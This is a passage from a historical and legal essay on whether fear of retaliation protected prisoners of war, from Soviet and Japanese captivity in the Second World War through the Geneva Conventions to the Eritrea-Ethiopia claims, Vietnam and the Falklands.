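The Soviet Union had little to threaten Germany with. At the start of 1942 it held roughly 10,000 German prisoners, while Germany had captured more than three million Soviet soldiers. Stalin also gave Germany no reason to think he would concede much to protect Soviet prisoners. His order of August 1941 described men who surrendered as traitors and threatened officers' families with arrest and soldiers' families with the loss of state support. The order is hard to reconcile with the July offer. He may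 have made the offer to help Soviet standing abroad, or he may have meant it and hardened his position as whole armies surrendered that summer.

German officials recorded that Hitler also refused because he did not want his troops in the East to believe that the Soviets would treat them properly. As in February 1945, he seems to have thought that soldiers who feared capture would fight harder.

### German and Italian prisoners in the Soviet Union

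Soviet regulations of July 1941 required camps to feed prisoners and treat the sick, and the government wanted their labour, but it often failed to keep them alive. Of the about 91,000 soldiers who surrendered at the end of the battle of Stalingrad in early 1943, only about 6,000 came home. They had been starving for weeks before they surrendered, and typhus spread through the camps that received them.

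Italian prisoners died at a higher rate than German prisoners in Soviet captivity, although Italy had done the Soviet Union far less harm than Germany had. Soviet records list about 49,000 Italian prisoners and nearly 28,000 deaths, a rate of 57%. The prisoners' health and the timing of their capture explain the difference much better than revenge does. The Red Army captured most of the Italians in the same winter as the Stalingrad prisoners, when they were already frozen and exhausted. Many of the Germans arrived later in the war, when there was more food.

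About a quarter of the Soviet Union's own labour camp inmates died in 1942, so German captives would have been in great danger even if their guards had wished them no harm. But guards and camp officials also neglected and robbed prisoners, and they knew how Germany was treating their countrymen. The death rates cannot show how many lives a kinder administration would have saved with the same food.

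### Japan's contempt for surrender

Japan signed the 1929 convention but did not ratify it. In 1934 its armed forces objected that the obligations would fall on Japan alone, because Japanese soldiers did not expect to become prisoners. They also worried that the treaty would double the range of enemy bombers, whose crews could fly one way, land in Japan and count on decent treatment. After war broke out in the Pacific, Japan promised to apply the convention with any necessary changes, which left it free to decide which changes were necessary.

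The Japanese army's field code of January 1941 told soldiers never to suffer the shame of capture. For leaders who believed this, *b* in the repeated game was close to zero, so the model predicts the high death rates in Japanese camps. The same belief also led guards to despise their prisoners, which could also explain the deaths. Both explanations start from Japan's view of surrender, so the death rates cannot be used to distinguish between them.

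Differences in death rates among Japan's prisoners can partly reflect their health at capture. Ferguson's rate for Americans is a third higher than his rate for the British, and the gap is wider in later American statistics. Most of the Americans had surrendered in the Philippines in the spring of 1942, after months on short rations, and many had malaria. Japanese forces then marched the men captured on Bataan about 100 km to a camp. The British who surrendered at Singapore that February were generally in better condition. A larger share of the Americans probably also drowned when Allied forces sank Japanese transports. Neither country could deter Japan much better than the other, so reciprocity probably explains little of the gap.

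The table omits Chinese soldiers, the largest group of captives held by Japan. Estimates of their number start at about 750,000, but Japan generally refused to treat them as prisoners of war, and nobody has a reliable count of how many died.

### Time, labour and food

A death rate also depends on how long captivity lasted. If a share *D* of prisoners dies over *n* months and the risk is constant, the risk in each month is

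1 − (1 − *D*)^(1/*n*).

Germany captured about 3.35 million Soviet soldiers in 1941, and about two million of them, or 60%, were dead by February 1942. Spread over seven months, that is a risk of death of about 12% a month. The actual risk was higher, since most of the men had been prisoners for less than seven months. An American held by Japan had a 40% chance of dying over forty months, or about 1.3% a month.

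Germany's need for workers later saved some Soviet prisoners. Hitler at first refused to let them into Germany because he thought they would contaminate it. Jacques explains that by spring 1942 the government no longer expected a quick victory that would return German soldiers to their jobs, so it began trying to keep its prisoners alive. Of some 3.7 million Soviet prisoners who had survived the first winter or were captured later, about 1.3 million died by the end of the war. This is still 35%, but over thirty-nine months it comes to a little over 1% a month. Fear of retaliation is an unlikely cause of the change, because the Soviet Union still held very few Germans when it began.

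Food shortages only partly explain the prisoners' deaths in the first winter, because Germany also decided who would go hungry. Before the invasion, German planners intended to feed the army from Soviet farmland and expected millions of people to starve as a result. In November 1941 the army's quartermaster general, Eduard Wagner, told senior staff officers that prisoners who did not work would have to starve.

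Germany did not give British prisoners enough food either. Two officials who wrote the Foreign Office's account of its wartime work on prisoners thought German rations had never met the convention's standard. Red Cross parcels made up much of the shortfall, and Germany let them in partly because German prisoners received parcels too. Soviet prisoners got almost nothing from outside, so reciprocity explains some of the difference in death rates that seems to come from food supply.

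Nazi racial ideas alone do not explain the differences in death rates. The Nazis regarded Serbs as inferior Slavs, and in 1941 Hitler ordered the army to treat captured Serbian officers as badly as possible, yet most Serbian prisoners survived. Germany's plans for Soviet territory seem to have mattered a great deal. Jacques argues that Germany meant to destroy its eastern enemy and settle the land, but expected the Western powers to survive the war. One commandant of a camp for Western airmen reminded his staff that the nations would have to live together again after the war. In the repeated game, a government that plans to eliminate its enemy has almost no future dealings to protect, so *d* falls towards zero.

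### Jewish soldiers in German captivity

Comparisons between countries mix all these causes. Comparing Jewish prisoners is narrower, because the same government held them all and was trying to murder every Jew it could reach.

Germany and its European allies captured about 200,000 Jewish soldiers. Around 85,000 had served in the Red Army, 60,000 to 65,000 in the Polish army and 55,000 in the French. The historian Raul Hilberg estimated that only 6,000 Soviet Jewish prisoners returned, which implies that about 93% died. Soviet Jewish prisoners faced the same hunger and cold as their comrades, and the SS was also looking for them. German soldiers checked prisoners for circumcision to identify Jews, and at first shot some Muslims by mistake.

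Most Jewish prisoners from the Western armies survived. Linenberg estimates that Germany held 2,200 Jews in British service and about 2,870 Americans. Schors (2025), reviewing the book based on Linenberg's thesis, gives a combined figure of about 4,700. The National WWII Museum puts the Americans alone at around 9,000, which is probably too high. Jacques gives a similar figure, 9,157, for Jewish Americans who were captured, went missing or died in service from causes other than combat.

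About 1,500 of the British group were volunteers from Palestine. Gelber recounts in *Palestinian POWs in German Captivity* that Germany captured most of them in Greece and Crete in 1941. More than 1,000 had fled to Palestine from Nazi persecution in Europe. Germany nevertheless treated them as British soldiers, and in October 1943 it sent 60 of them home in an exchange of badly wounded prisoners.

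The German high command sometimes ordered proper treatment even for Jewish prisoners of war. On 29 July 1941, twelve days after Heydrich told his men to find and kill Soviet Jewish prisoners, it instructed camps to give a full military funeral to Jewish prisoners from other armies who died in captivity. At the Janina coal mine in Upper Silesia, Jewish prisoners from the British army did so little work, probably through sabotage and refusal, that in 1943 the Germans replaced them with inmates from Auschwitz, who would not have lived long if they had refused to work.

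These prisoners still suffered for being Jewish. Guards hit some of them and gave them the dirtiest jobs, and a few camps sent them to clear unexploded bombs. Many expected to die. The philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, a French prisoner who told the Germans he was Jewish, spent years in a Jewish forestry detachment. He later wrote that a deferred death sentence seemed to hang over their work and laughter.

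Prisoner-of-war status protected Jews, and losing it could be fatal. In late 1939 and early 1940, Germany released many Jewish soldiers of the Polish army from its overcrowded prisoner-of-war camps. This made them civilians, and most were later sent to concentration camps.

### How far fear of retaliation protected them

Germany had reason to be careful with Jewish prisoners of war from Britain and America. Its manuals warned camp commandants that violating the convention could have serious consequences for Germans in enemy hands. The camps had also registered these prisoners and reported their names, and neutral inspectors could ask what had become of them. The historian Simon MacKenzie argues that they survived because Germany could not have murdered them in secret.

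Most French Jewish prisoners survived while Germany was deporting and murdering their families, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. After the armistice of 1940 France held no German prisoners, though the Free French later captured some. France's Vichy government persecuted Jews itself, and the Prisoners of War Museum (2022) notes that it tolerated the segregation of Jewish prisoners, while Britain objected to it. Germany may have worried about losing Vichy's cooperation, or about what Britain would conclude if French Jews began to disappear from the camps, but no known document shows Hitler reasoning this way.

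Fear of retaliation may explain a smaller difference. German camps usually put French Jews in separate barracks, but Linenberg found only 11 cases in which they succeeded in separating British or American Jews. Other prisoners also contributed to this difference by often obstructing the separations. In January 1945 the commandant of a camp near Ziegenhain ordered the American Jews to report to him. Master Sergeant Roddie Edmonds, the prisoners' spokesman, had about 1,000 men, Jews and non-Jews together, stand outside their barracks and told the commandant, "We are all Jews". The commandant threatened Edmonds with a pistol and then gave up.

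The risk of retaliation did not always restrain Hitler. After 76 Allied airmen escaped from a camp at Sagan in March 1944, he had 50 of the recaptured men shot, even though Britain held many German prisoners.

Jacques offers a different explanation, that German officers regarded the Western armies as equals and thought abusing such opponents would dishonour the German soldier. Jewish soldiers in those armies received the same respect, but Jewish civilians, whom the SS and police dealt with, did not. This would account for the treatment of French prisoners, which retaliation does not easily explain. It also explains how the same army could behave so differently in the East, where its leaders told it that the enemy was not honourable.

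The treatment of other minorities in the French army makes it doubtful that a respected uniform was enough to protect prisoners. In 1940 German troops massacred about 3,000 of the army's West African soldiers after capturing them, and by some estimates up to a fifth of those who reached the camps died. Spanish Republicans who had fled Franco's victory in the Spanish Civil War had also served in the French army. The German military office in charge of prisoners let the Gestapo into its camps to identify them, and 8,000 to 9,000 were sent to concentration camps, of whom only about 1,500 survived. Neither Vichy nor Franco's government tried to help them, so Germany could kill them without offending any government whose reaction mattered to it.

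Linenberg thinks that no single motive saved the Western Jewish prisoners, but that the absence of an order from Hitler mattered most. Many of the officers who ran the prisoner system had served in the old imperial army and believed in treating an enemy honourably. They repeatedly refused SS demands for the Jewish prisoners. But Linenberg is sure they would have obeyed Hitler, as they did over the Spaniards.

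Linenberg suggests that Hitler might have meant to murder these prisoners once he had won the war and no longer had to think about Germans in Allied camps, but acknowledges that this is a guess. If Linenberg is right, the officers' sense of honour mattered only because Hitler never told them to ignore it, and he may have held back for fear of retaliation. That fear would then have been more important than the officers' own motives suggest.

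In October 1944 the SS general Gottlob Berger took over the prisoner office. He required commandants to segregate Jewish prisoners, but also told them to treat these prisoners like others from the same army. By then Germany was plainly losing, and Linenberg argues that Berger and his subordinates feared what the victors would do to them personally. This too was deterrence, but the threat was a trial, which the Allies could make credible without harming German prisoners. In 1949 a court at Nuremberg sentenced Berger to 25 years in prison, which was later reduced to ten, mainly because he had helped to protect prisoners.

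### Berga

The worst exception for American prisoners began at Bad Orb, a camp in western Germany crowded with men captured in the Ardennes. In January 1945 the camp was ordered to supply 350 workers. Guards had already moved about 80 Jews to a separate barracks, and the commandant told the prisoners' spokesman, Johann Kasten, to identify the rest. Kasten refused. At a parade on 25 January the Jewish prisoners were told to step forward, and when nobody moved, guards picked out men who looked Jewish to them or had Jewish-sounding names. They filled the remaining places with supposed troublemakers, including Kasten.

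The 350 men left on 8 February in boxcars without food or water, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. At Berga, in eastern Germany, they dug tunnels twelve hours a day. The museum's *Berga-Elster ("Schwalbe V")* states that the tunnels were for an underground fuel plant and that the Americans lived apart from the more than 3,300 prisoners the SS sent there from the Buchenwald concentration camp. About 70 of the Americans died, most of them on a forced march in April. This 20% death rate was the highest of any camp in Europe that held British or American prisoners.

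The SS treated the Jews and non-Jews among these Americans equally brutally, so antisemitism helps explain the selection more than the deaths. The United States held hundreds of thousands of Germans and could have threatened to retaliate, but only if it had known what was happening. Swiss inspectors had visited Bad Orb on 24 January, the day before the parade. They returned on 23 March but did not mention the missing men in their report.

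## How the law stopped depending on reciprocity, 1863 to 1977

In 1941 Germany excused its treatment of Soviet prisoners on the grounds that the Soviet Union had not ratified the 1929 Geneva Convention. This relied on the old principle that a state owes a treaty's protections only to enemies who have also accepted it. The legal scholar Sean Watts calls this obligational reciprocity in *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009). He distinguishes it from observational reciprocity, which allows a state to stop following rules it has accepted once the enemy breaks them. Between 1863 and 1977 governments removed most of both from the law on prisoners of war, but lawyers still disagree about how much remains.

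### Retaliation under the Lieber Code

The *Lieber Code*, which the Union issued to its army in April 1863, required captors to feed prisoners and treat them humanely. It forbade revenge on them through hunger, mutilation or cruel imprisonment. But Article 59 made every prisoner liable to retaliation, so one who had broken no rule could lawfully suffer for what his army had done.

Francis Lieber thought armies could not give up retaliation, because a reckless enemy often left them no other protection against further outrages. He tried to limit it through Article 28, which required a commander to inquire carefully into what had happened and forbade retaliation merely for revenge. The response did not have to resemble the crime. Article 58 prescribed death as the retaliation for enslaving captured Union soldiers, because the Union could not enslave anyone in return.

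A soldier's right to quarter depended even more directly on how his comrades behaved. Article 62 denied quarter to enemy troops who refused it to any portion of the Union army, a rule that would have covered Forrest's cavalry after the killing of Black soldiers at Fort Pillow. Union troops could still execute a man they had spared if they discovered within three days of the battle that his corps gave no quarter.

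*Expectations of Reciprocity in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Peeler 2016) finds the same acceptance of reprisals in the Oxford Manual of 1880, an influential draft code for land warfare. The manual called for armies to try offenders and to use reprisals only when they could not catch them. It acknowledged that reprisals make the innocent suffer for the guilty.

### The Hague Conventions

The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 protected prisoners only if every state in the war had joined the treaty. If one of ten belligerents had not joined, the treaty did not bind the other nine, even toward one another. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate, defended this condition by comparing the treaty to a mutual insurance association, whose rules bind only its members.

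The Martens clause, by contrast, kept soldiers and civilians under the protection of established custom, the laws of humanity and the public conscience in cases the treaty did not cover. It gave captives some basis for a legal claim outside the treaty but did not specify how a captor had to feed or house them.

The delegates avoided regulating reprisals because they feared that any rule would seem to approve them. A captor could therefore retaliate against prisoners even when the treaty was in force. In the First World War, France went further and argued that because of German breaches, the Hague rules no longer applied between the two countries.

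### The ban on reprisals in 1929

After the war the Red Cross movement began drafting a convention that would forbid reprisals against prisoners. Lord Younger, a British delegate to a lawyers' conference in 1921, objected that no state would give up such an effective way of protecting its own captured men. The Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven argues that a clear ban was bound to make reprisals rarer, because nobody could dispute any longer that they were illegal.

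The Geneva Convention of 1929 included the ban and dropped the Hague condition, so a non-party's entry into a war no longer released the parties from their duties to each other. But a party still owed nothing to a non-party under the convention, and Germany exploited this gap against the Soviet Union in 1941. According to Morrow, the Soviet Union had stayed out because the convention let captors treat officers and ordinary soldiers differently.

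Britain, Canada and Germany all broke the ban on reprisals in the shackling crisis of 1942. Peeler argues that governments continued to use reprisals because they worked, but the British reprisal freed nobody. His case of Bir Hakeim, in Libya, is better evidence that fear of retaliation protected prisoners. Germany captured Free French soldiers there in 1942. Under its armistice with France these men were outlaws, yet Germany treated them as prisoners of war because it worried that the Allies might retaliate against captured Germans.

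### The conventions of 1949

In 1949 governments agreed on four new conventions, the third of which covers prisoners of war. All four begin with the same three articles. Common Article 1 commits the parties to respect and ensure respect for the conventions "in all circumstances".

Under Common Article 2, the conventions apply to any armed conflict between parties, even if one government denies that it is at war. If a state that has not ratified joins the conflict, the parties remain bound to one another, and they must also apply the conventions to that state if it "accepts and applies" them. Suppose state A has ratified and its enemy B has not. If B accepts the conventions and treats A's captured soldiers accordingly, A must do the same for B's. If B stops, A's duty to B under the conventions ends. This rule is reciprocal, but it has lost almost all practical importance because every state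 has since ratified.

Common Article 3 forbids both sides in a civil war from murdering, torturing or humiliating people who have stopped fighting. Rebels cannot sign the conventions, so the government's duties cannot depend on a matching signature. The negotiators also removed a draft clause that would have made those duties depend on how the rebels behaved. In 1986 the International Court of Justice described these rules as a minimum for all armed conflicts. But they do not make a captured rebel a prisoner of war, so a government may still try him for taking up arms.

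Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention requires captors to treat prisoners humanely at all times and repeats the ban on reprisals. Articles 129 and 130 make it a crime to kill, torture or seriously injure a prisoner, and require every party to try offenders of any nationality or hand them over for trial. A wronged government could now demand that the person responsible be punished, though during a war he was usually out of its reach.

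A captor whose enemy breaks these rules may protest, publicise the abuse and prosecute any offender it catches. It may also withdraw favours that the convention does not require, such as a voluntary exchange of able-bodied prisoners. But it may not let anyone's treatment fall below the convention's standard.

The conventions also limit a state's power to escape its obligations by withdrawing during a war, as the ILA Reporter, an Australian law blog, points out. Such a withdrawal takes effect only after the state has made peace and the prisoners have gone home. A renunciation like the one Hitler considered in February 1945 would therefore take effect too late to change the prisoners' rights.

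### Article 60(5) of the Vienna Convention

If one country seriously violates a treaty, such as a trade agreement, the other may usually suspend it. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, sets out this right. But paragraph 5 of the article, which Switzerland proposed, makes an exception for provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people, especially bans on reprisals.

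Peeler has two objections to using this paragraph of the Vienna Convention as proof that reciprocity has gone. The Convention came into force only in 1980 and does not apply to earlier treaties, so strictly it does not cover the prisoner conventions. He also cites an expert at the negotiations who found it strange to forbid a state from suspending a treaty it was free to leave.

Neither objection would help a captor who wanted to retaliate. The 1949 convention has its own ban on reprisals, and because withdrawal takes effect only after the prisoners have left, a state cannot use it to punish the enemy by mistreating prisoners.

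### The 1977 Protocol and its reservations

By the 1970s many wars were between colonial governments and independence movements. In Algeria, the National Liberation Front had declared in 1956 and 1958 that it would apply the prisoner convention to captured French soldiers, hoping France would do the same. The First Additional Protocol of 1977 classed wars against colonial rule as international, so captured members of these movements could qualify as prisoners of war. It also repeated the words "in all circumstances" and extended the ban on reprisals to civilians.

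Western governments worried that they would owe duties to fighters who accepted none in return. An American delegate said reciprocity and mutual interest were perhaps the strongest pressures for compliance. He doubted that a country under massive attack could avoid responding in kind. The United States has never ratified the protocol.

Britain ratified Additional Protocol I with a reservation. If an enemy seriously and deliberately attacked civilians, Britain claimed the right to respond with measures that the protocol otherwise forbids. It would do so only after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government. No state objected, although the reservation seems to contradict the articles it qualifies. The reservation expressly excludes anything that the 1949 Geneva Conventions prohibit, so it gives Britain no right to harm prisoners.

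### Who counts as a prisoner of war

The law is still fairly reciprocal about who qualifies as a prisoner of war. Under Article 4 of the third convention, members of militias and resistance movements qualify only if their group belongs to a party to the conflict, has a responsible commander, wears a distinctive sign, carries arms openly and follows the laws of war. Members of a resistance group that routinely killed its captives could therefore lose their prisoner-of-war status. The 1977 Protocol instead requires armed forces to have a disciplinary system that enforces the law, which Peeler regards as a new version of the same bargain.

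Peeler, in *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* (2019), explains these conditions with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between primary and secondary rules. Primary rules impose duties, such as feeding prisoners, while secondary rules, as Peeler uses the term, determine when those duties apply. He argues that governments removed open reciprocity from the duties but kept it in the rules about who benefits from them.

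Peeler also counts as examples of reciprocity the reservations that the Soviet Union and its allies made to Article 85, which lets a prisoner keep his status after a war crimes conviction. Hungary, for example, insisted on treating such men like other convicted criminals. This is a weak example of reciprocity, since the prisoner loses protection because of his own acts, regardless of how his government treats enemy prisoners.

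### The prisoners of the Eritrean–Ethiopian war

Eritrea and Ethiopia went to war in May 1998. Their peace agreement of 12 December 2000 set up the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a panel of five lawyers that judged each government's claims against the other. Its *Partial Award, Prisoners of War—Eritrea's Claim 17* (2003) concerns the roughly 2,600 Eritreans Ethiopia held.

Eritrea did not join the Geneva Conventions until August 2000, after most of the fighting. Under the Hague condition, neither country would have had any treaty obligations to prisoners it took from the other before then. The Commission held that customary law had bound both countries from the start. It presumed that the conventions reflected this custom, and a government that disagreed about a particular rule had to prove its case.

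The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission found Ethiopia liable for making prisoners walk barefoot, giving them inadequate medical care until December 2000 and subjecting them to compulsory indoctrination. The companion award, *Partial Award, Prisoners of War, Ethiopia's Claim 4* (2003), found Eritrea liable for keeping the ICRC out of its camps until August 2000. The Commission held each government responsible for its own violations, regardless of what the other had done.

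The Commission was less strict about sending prisoners home. Article 118 of the third convention requires captors to release prisoners without delay once active hostilities end, and makes no exception for a captor whose enemy is slow to do the same. The two governments released their prisoners as follows.

| Period | Sent home by Ethiopia | Sent home by Eritrea |
|---|---:|---:|
| December 2000 to March 2001 | 855 | 628 |
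| October 2001 to February 2002 | 81 | 49 |
| August 2002 | 0 | 294 |
| November 2002 | 1,287 | 0 |
| Total | 2,223 | 971 |

In August 2001 the Ethiopian foreign ministry announced that it was suspending releases. It wanted Eritrea to explain what had happened to a captured pilot and 36 militiamen and police officers who were missing from the lists of prisoners. Eritrea responded by halting its own releases.

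Eritrea argued before the Commission that a few missing men could not justify holding nearly 1,300 prisoners for another year, and that the suspension was an illegal reprisal. The Commission called these arguments "well founded in law" but rejected this part of the claim. It reasoned that a state that has not been totally defeated is unlikely to release all its prisoners without some assurance about its own, and cannot reasonably be expected to. Each side's conduct had to be reasonable and "broadly commensurate" with the other's. The Commission also gave weight to the ICRC vice-president's statement in May 2002 that Ethiopia was not violating the conventions.

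Eritrea sent its last prisoners home in August 2002, but Ethiopia kept its remaining prisoners until 29 November. The Commission allowed three weeks for practical arrangements and held Ethiopia responsible for the other 77 days. When Ethiopia released these prisoners, it no longer had any of its own to recover. But it had promised the ICRC's president to free them, and the Commission was about to hear Eritrea's claim.

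The Commission let the timing of one side's releases depend partly on the other's conduct, so the summary printed with the award is misleading when it states that repatriation does not require reciprocity. The Commission did not apply the same reasoning to food or medical care.

A legal claim is also a slow substitute for a reprisal. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission*, the Commission did not deliver its final awards until August 2009.

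### Whether the duties are unconditional

The ICRC commentary on the 1949 conventions, edited by Jean Pictet, describes the parties' duties as "unilateral engagements solemnly contracted before the world". On this reading, a state makes its promise to every other party and to itself, so one enemy's breach does not cancel it. The Ukrainian Red Cross's *The Principle of Non-Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* applies the same principle to prisoners of war, the wounded and civilians.

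Peeler replies that the phrase "in all circumstances" dates from 1929, when delegates wanted the convention to keep binding its parties even if a non-party entered the war. None of them claimed that a state had to keep complying if its enemy persistently did not. In 1949 the delegates spent little time on the phrase. A critique published by the Lieber Institute adds that Pictet's commentary was its editors' private work, not an official ICRC position, but accepts that Pictet clearly rejected reciprocity as a condition.

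Peeler may well be right about the original meaning of the phrase. But the duty to treat prisoners humanely does not depend on that phrase alone, because Article 13 applies at all times and explicitly bans reprisals.

Watts accepts that the treaties of the late twentieth century softened reciprocity, but thinks it remains a critical part of the law of war. One of his examples is that the nuclear powers insisted the 1977 Protocol did not restrict nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that governments wanted to preserve some means of retaliation, but it has little bearing on prisoners.

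Peeler has since moved closer to the ICRC's position. In 2016 he argued that common Article 2 preserved reciprocity in the text of the law. In the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026), he writes that the Geneva Conventions abolished formal legal reciprocity. He now emphasizes strategic reciprocity more, in which a government shows restraint because it expects benefits such as better treatment for its own soldiers or a better reputation.

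This makes the disagreement much smaller, because the ICRC's claim is about what the law requires and Peeler's is mainly about why governments obey it. Peeler also makes a testable prediction in his 2019 book. He expects the United States to grant prisoner-of-war status to insurgents who break the rules if they hold, or might capture, many Americans, and to withhold it if they pose no such threat.

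In *The End of Reciprocity* (2009), Mark Osiel considers the law incoherent about when a state may respond in kind to a breach, but he thinks the law is right to reject both perfect reciprocity and a total ban on such responses. The Claims Commission took a similar middle course on repatriation. The 1949 text leaves much less room for compromise on the treatment of prisoners in custody.

### How an unconditional rule can work through reciprocity

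Morrow explains that a treaty can impose unconditional duties and still depend on reciprocity, because governments at war have to enforce the convention themselves. He calls reciprocity the "unstated but recognized tool of enforcement". The treaty gives each side the same standard for judging whether the other has committed a serious violation.

An unconditional text may even suit this purpose better than a conditional one. Suppose two enemies both intend to treat prisoners decently, but each month there is a 5% chance that a rogue guard or a false report makes one of them appear to have broken the rules. If any apparent breach released the other side from its duties, the arrangement would have a 29% chance (0.95²⁴) of lasting two years. If both sides instead responded only to massive violations, and the chance of one was 0.5% a month, it would have an 89% chance. An unconditional rule encourages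 this patience because it gives governments no legal excuse to retaliate over small breaches.

Ratification could also help governments predict how an enemy would behave. Morrow argues that some states, such as Japan, did not ratify the 1929 convention because they did not intend to comply with it. Ratification was an imperfect guide even then, since Germany had ratified. Iran and Iraq were both parties to the 1949 convention when they went to war in 1980, and both broadly violated it. Now that every state has ratified, membership no longer helps a government tell which enemies will keep the rules.

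## Restraint without a return, 1945 to 2003

When Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Western Allies had recovered their own captured soldiers and still held millions of Germans. American officials had warned during the war that the slightest departure from the Geneva Convention would bring retaliation on captured Americans, but that danger had now passed.

*Die „vermißte Million“* (Smith, 1992) describes how British officials in 1944 wanted to keep German prisoners as workers after the war, and considered giving them a different legal status to avoid the convention's limits. The United States at first objected. Because it feared that news of the talks would endanger Americans in German camps, it assured Berlin through Switzerland that it would continue to apply the convention strictly.

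By February 1945 the American army expected more prisoners than it could feed. Washington agreed to let commanders class newly surrendered men as "disarmed enemy forces" instead of prisoners of war, and Britain adopted a similar label. Both governments hid the change while Germany still held their soldiers, which is good evidence that they feared retaliation.

### What the new label changed

The convention entitled prisoners to between 2,000 and 3,000 calories a day, depending on their work. The Allies did not consider themselves bound to give disarmed enemy forces this ration. These men also received no pay, could not choose spokesmen to complain for them, and mostly could not write home.

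The label alone does not explain the deaths that followed. Conditions were worst in temporary camps in the fields along the Rhine, which held more than a million men. According to Blätter zum Land's *Kriegsgefangenschaft in den Rheinwiesenlagern (1945 bis 1948)* (2024), most of these men still officially counted as prisoners of war, and the army treated both groups much alike. The army divided the fields into wire cages for 5,000 to 10,000 men. Most slept in the open or in holes they had dug, and some waited weeks for their first bread. Supplies improved from May and were largely adequate by July.

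Food was short. The Allies had about 20 million people to feed in Europe besides American troops, and Roosevelt and Churchill told each other that they could not ship everything the supreme commander, Dwight Eisenhower, wanted. The American army cut the rations of its own soldiers in desk jobs by a tenth. It had also begun to economise on German prisoners' food while Germany could still retaliate. Old Magazine Articles' *abuse of ww2 prisoners* quotes an American general telling Congress that the army had changed the prisoners' menus to save food in July 1944 and again in February 1945.

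But scarcity cannot explain why some American units took tents, coats and blankets from prisoners and burned them, or why the army kept the Red Cross out of the camps. Smith attributes much of the soldiers' indifference to anger at Germans, which grew when the Allies liberated the concentration camps that spring. A historian quoted in Fandom's *Food in occupied Germany* argues that the Allies made less effort to find food and shelter because Germany could no longer retaliate. Both explanations are plausible but hard to separate, because anger peaked just as the danger of retaliation disappeared.

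### How many Germans died

The army failed to register many prisoners and deaths, so every total is an estimate. Blätter zum Land gives 5,000 to 10,000 deaths in the Rhine camps, less than 1% of the prisoners. But it also reports an estimate of 3,500 to 4,500 for the camp at Bretzenheim alone, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 5,000. WW2 Days' *Allies Set Up Rhine Meadow Camps for German Prisoners* cites official American figures of 3,000 to 6,000 and German figures of 8,000 to 40,000.

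If 10,000 of a million men in the Rhine camps died over two months, the risk of death was about 0.5% a month. This is well below the long-run average of 1.3% for Americans held by Japan and far below the 12% for Soviet prisoners in the winter of 1941. At the highest estimate, 40,000 deaths, the risk would be 2% a month, above the Japanese camps' average, though only for a short time.

In *Other Losses* (1989), the Canadian novelist James Bacque accused Eisenhower of deliberately starving up to a million Germans to death. He took his title from a column in American army reports, which he read as a record of deaths. Smith explains that the column also included deserters and militiamen whom the army had released without papers. By December 1945 the column totaled more than two million, more than the number of deaths Bacque alleged.

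More than a million German soldiers were still missing, which helped make Bacque's claim seem plausible, but German tracing records indicate that most had disappeared on the Eastern Front or in Soviet captivity. According to Publishers Weekly's *Eisenhower and the German POWs*, historians who met in New Orleans in 1990 to examine his charges rejected them but did find widespread mistreatment. Bacque and Fisher, a retired American army historian who had helped with the research, later called the criticism of their work incorrect and deceitful.

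The army's conduct is also evidence against there having been a plan to kill the prisoners, since it had released about two-thirds of them by early August. It handed over hundreds of thousands of others to France for reconstruction work. That autumn the Red Cross warned that some 200,000 Germans in French hands were starving. The United States stopped the transfers, took back thousands of the weakest men and sent food for the rest. Germany had no government that could reward or punish the Americans for this.

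But American concern had limits. The United States soon resumed the transfers, and within months the Red Cross again reported widespread malnutrition. The United States also waited until February 1946 to let the Red Cross assist prisoners in the American zone of Germany, according to Fandom's *American food policy in occupied Germany*. Concern for its reputation may explain the American response to the Red Cross warning as well as conviction does. Domestic opinion mattered too. American trade unions objected to forced labour, and Washington pressed its allies to send the prisoners home.

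### Executions and prisoner status in Vietnam

In Vietnam the United States held no prisoners it could use to bargain for the protection of its own captured soldiers. Riots in its Korean War camps had left it unwilling to run camps again, so it questioned captured fighters briefly and handed them to its ally, South Vietnam. The South Vietnamese government regarded the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, as rebels and executed some of them. In June 1965 the Viet Cong executed an American sergeant, Harold Bennett, in reprisal. They executed two more Americans, Humbert Versace and Kenneth Roraback, in September.

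Peeler traces the American response through government cables. The military chiefs asked for permission to bomb North Vietnam if the Viet Cong executed another prisoner, but the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, refused to make reprisals a standing policy. Officials in Saigon discussed putting bounties on communist leaders. Instead, the United States told the ICRC in August that it would follow the principles of the Geneva Conventions, and pressed South Vietnam to do the same. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, wrote in November that visible compliance was "one of best available protections against further mistreatment American prisoners".

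In May 1966 the American command extended prisoner-of-war protection to captured Viet Cong, except those it suspected of terrorism, sabotage or spying. Panels of at least three officers decided doubtful cases. In December 1967 the command extended the protection to village guerrillas who had taken part in combat. Peeler argues that the law did not require such generosity, because the Viet Cong did not follow the laws of war.

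The number of captured Americans had risen from fewer than ten before the troop build-up of 1965 to nearly 150 by the end of 1966. The timing supports Peeler's view that Washington hoped for better treatment in return. Rusk's cables are also more convincing evidence than a speech would be, because he did not write them for the public. Yet in one of them he also mentions the two governments' image abroad. Colonel George Prugh, the command's chief lawyer, expected wider prisoner status to reduce criticism of the war. American soldiers carried a card warning that even a beaten enemy would fight on if he expected torture or death. Washington had so many reasons to adopt the policy that it is impossible to say how much conviction contributed.

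North Vietnam called captured American airmen war criminals and tortured many of them until late 1969, but the United States kept its policy on prisoner-of-war status. Peeler interprets the policy's extension in 1967 as a second attempt to get something in return. The United States may also have acted out of conviction or concern for its reputation, since it kept the policy for years without reciprocation. Prisoner-of-war status did not guarantee decent treatment. South Vietnamese forces often tortured captives, and American soldiers sometimes killed them.

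### Argentine prisoners in the Falklands

Britain had far fewer captured men to protect in 1982. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April and soon sent home the Royal Marines it captured. The Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June, leaving Britain with about 11,000 prisoners while Argentina held one, the British pilot Jeffrey Glover.

Britain sent most of the Argentines home within two weeks. It kept nearly 600, including their commander, Mario Menéndez, until July, hoping to make Argentina declare an end to hostilities. The quick releases are weak evidence that Britain acted on principle, because winter had begun and Britain lacked shelter for so many men after a ship carrying most of its force's tents sank in May.

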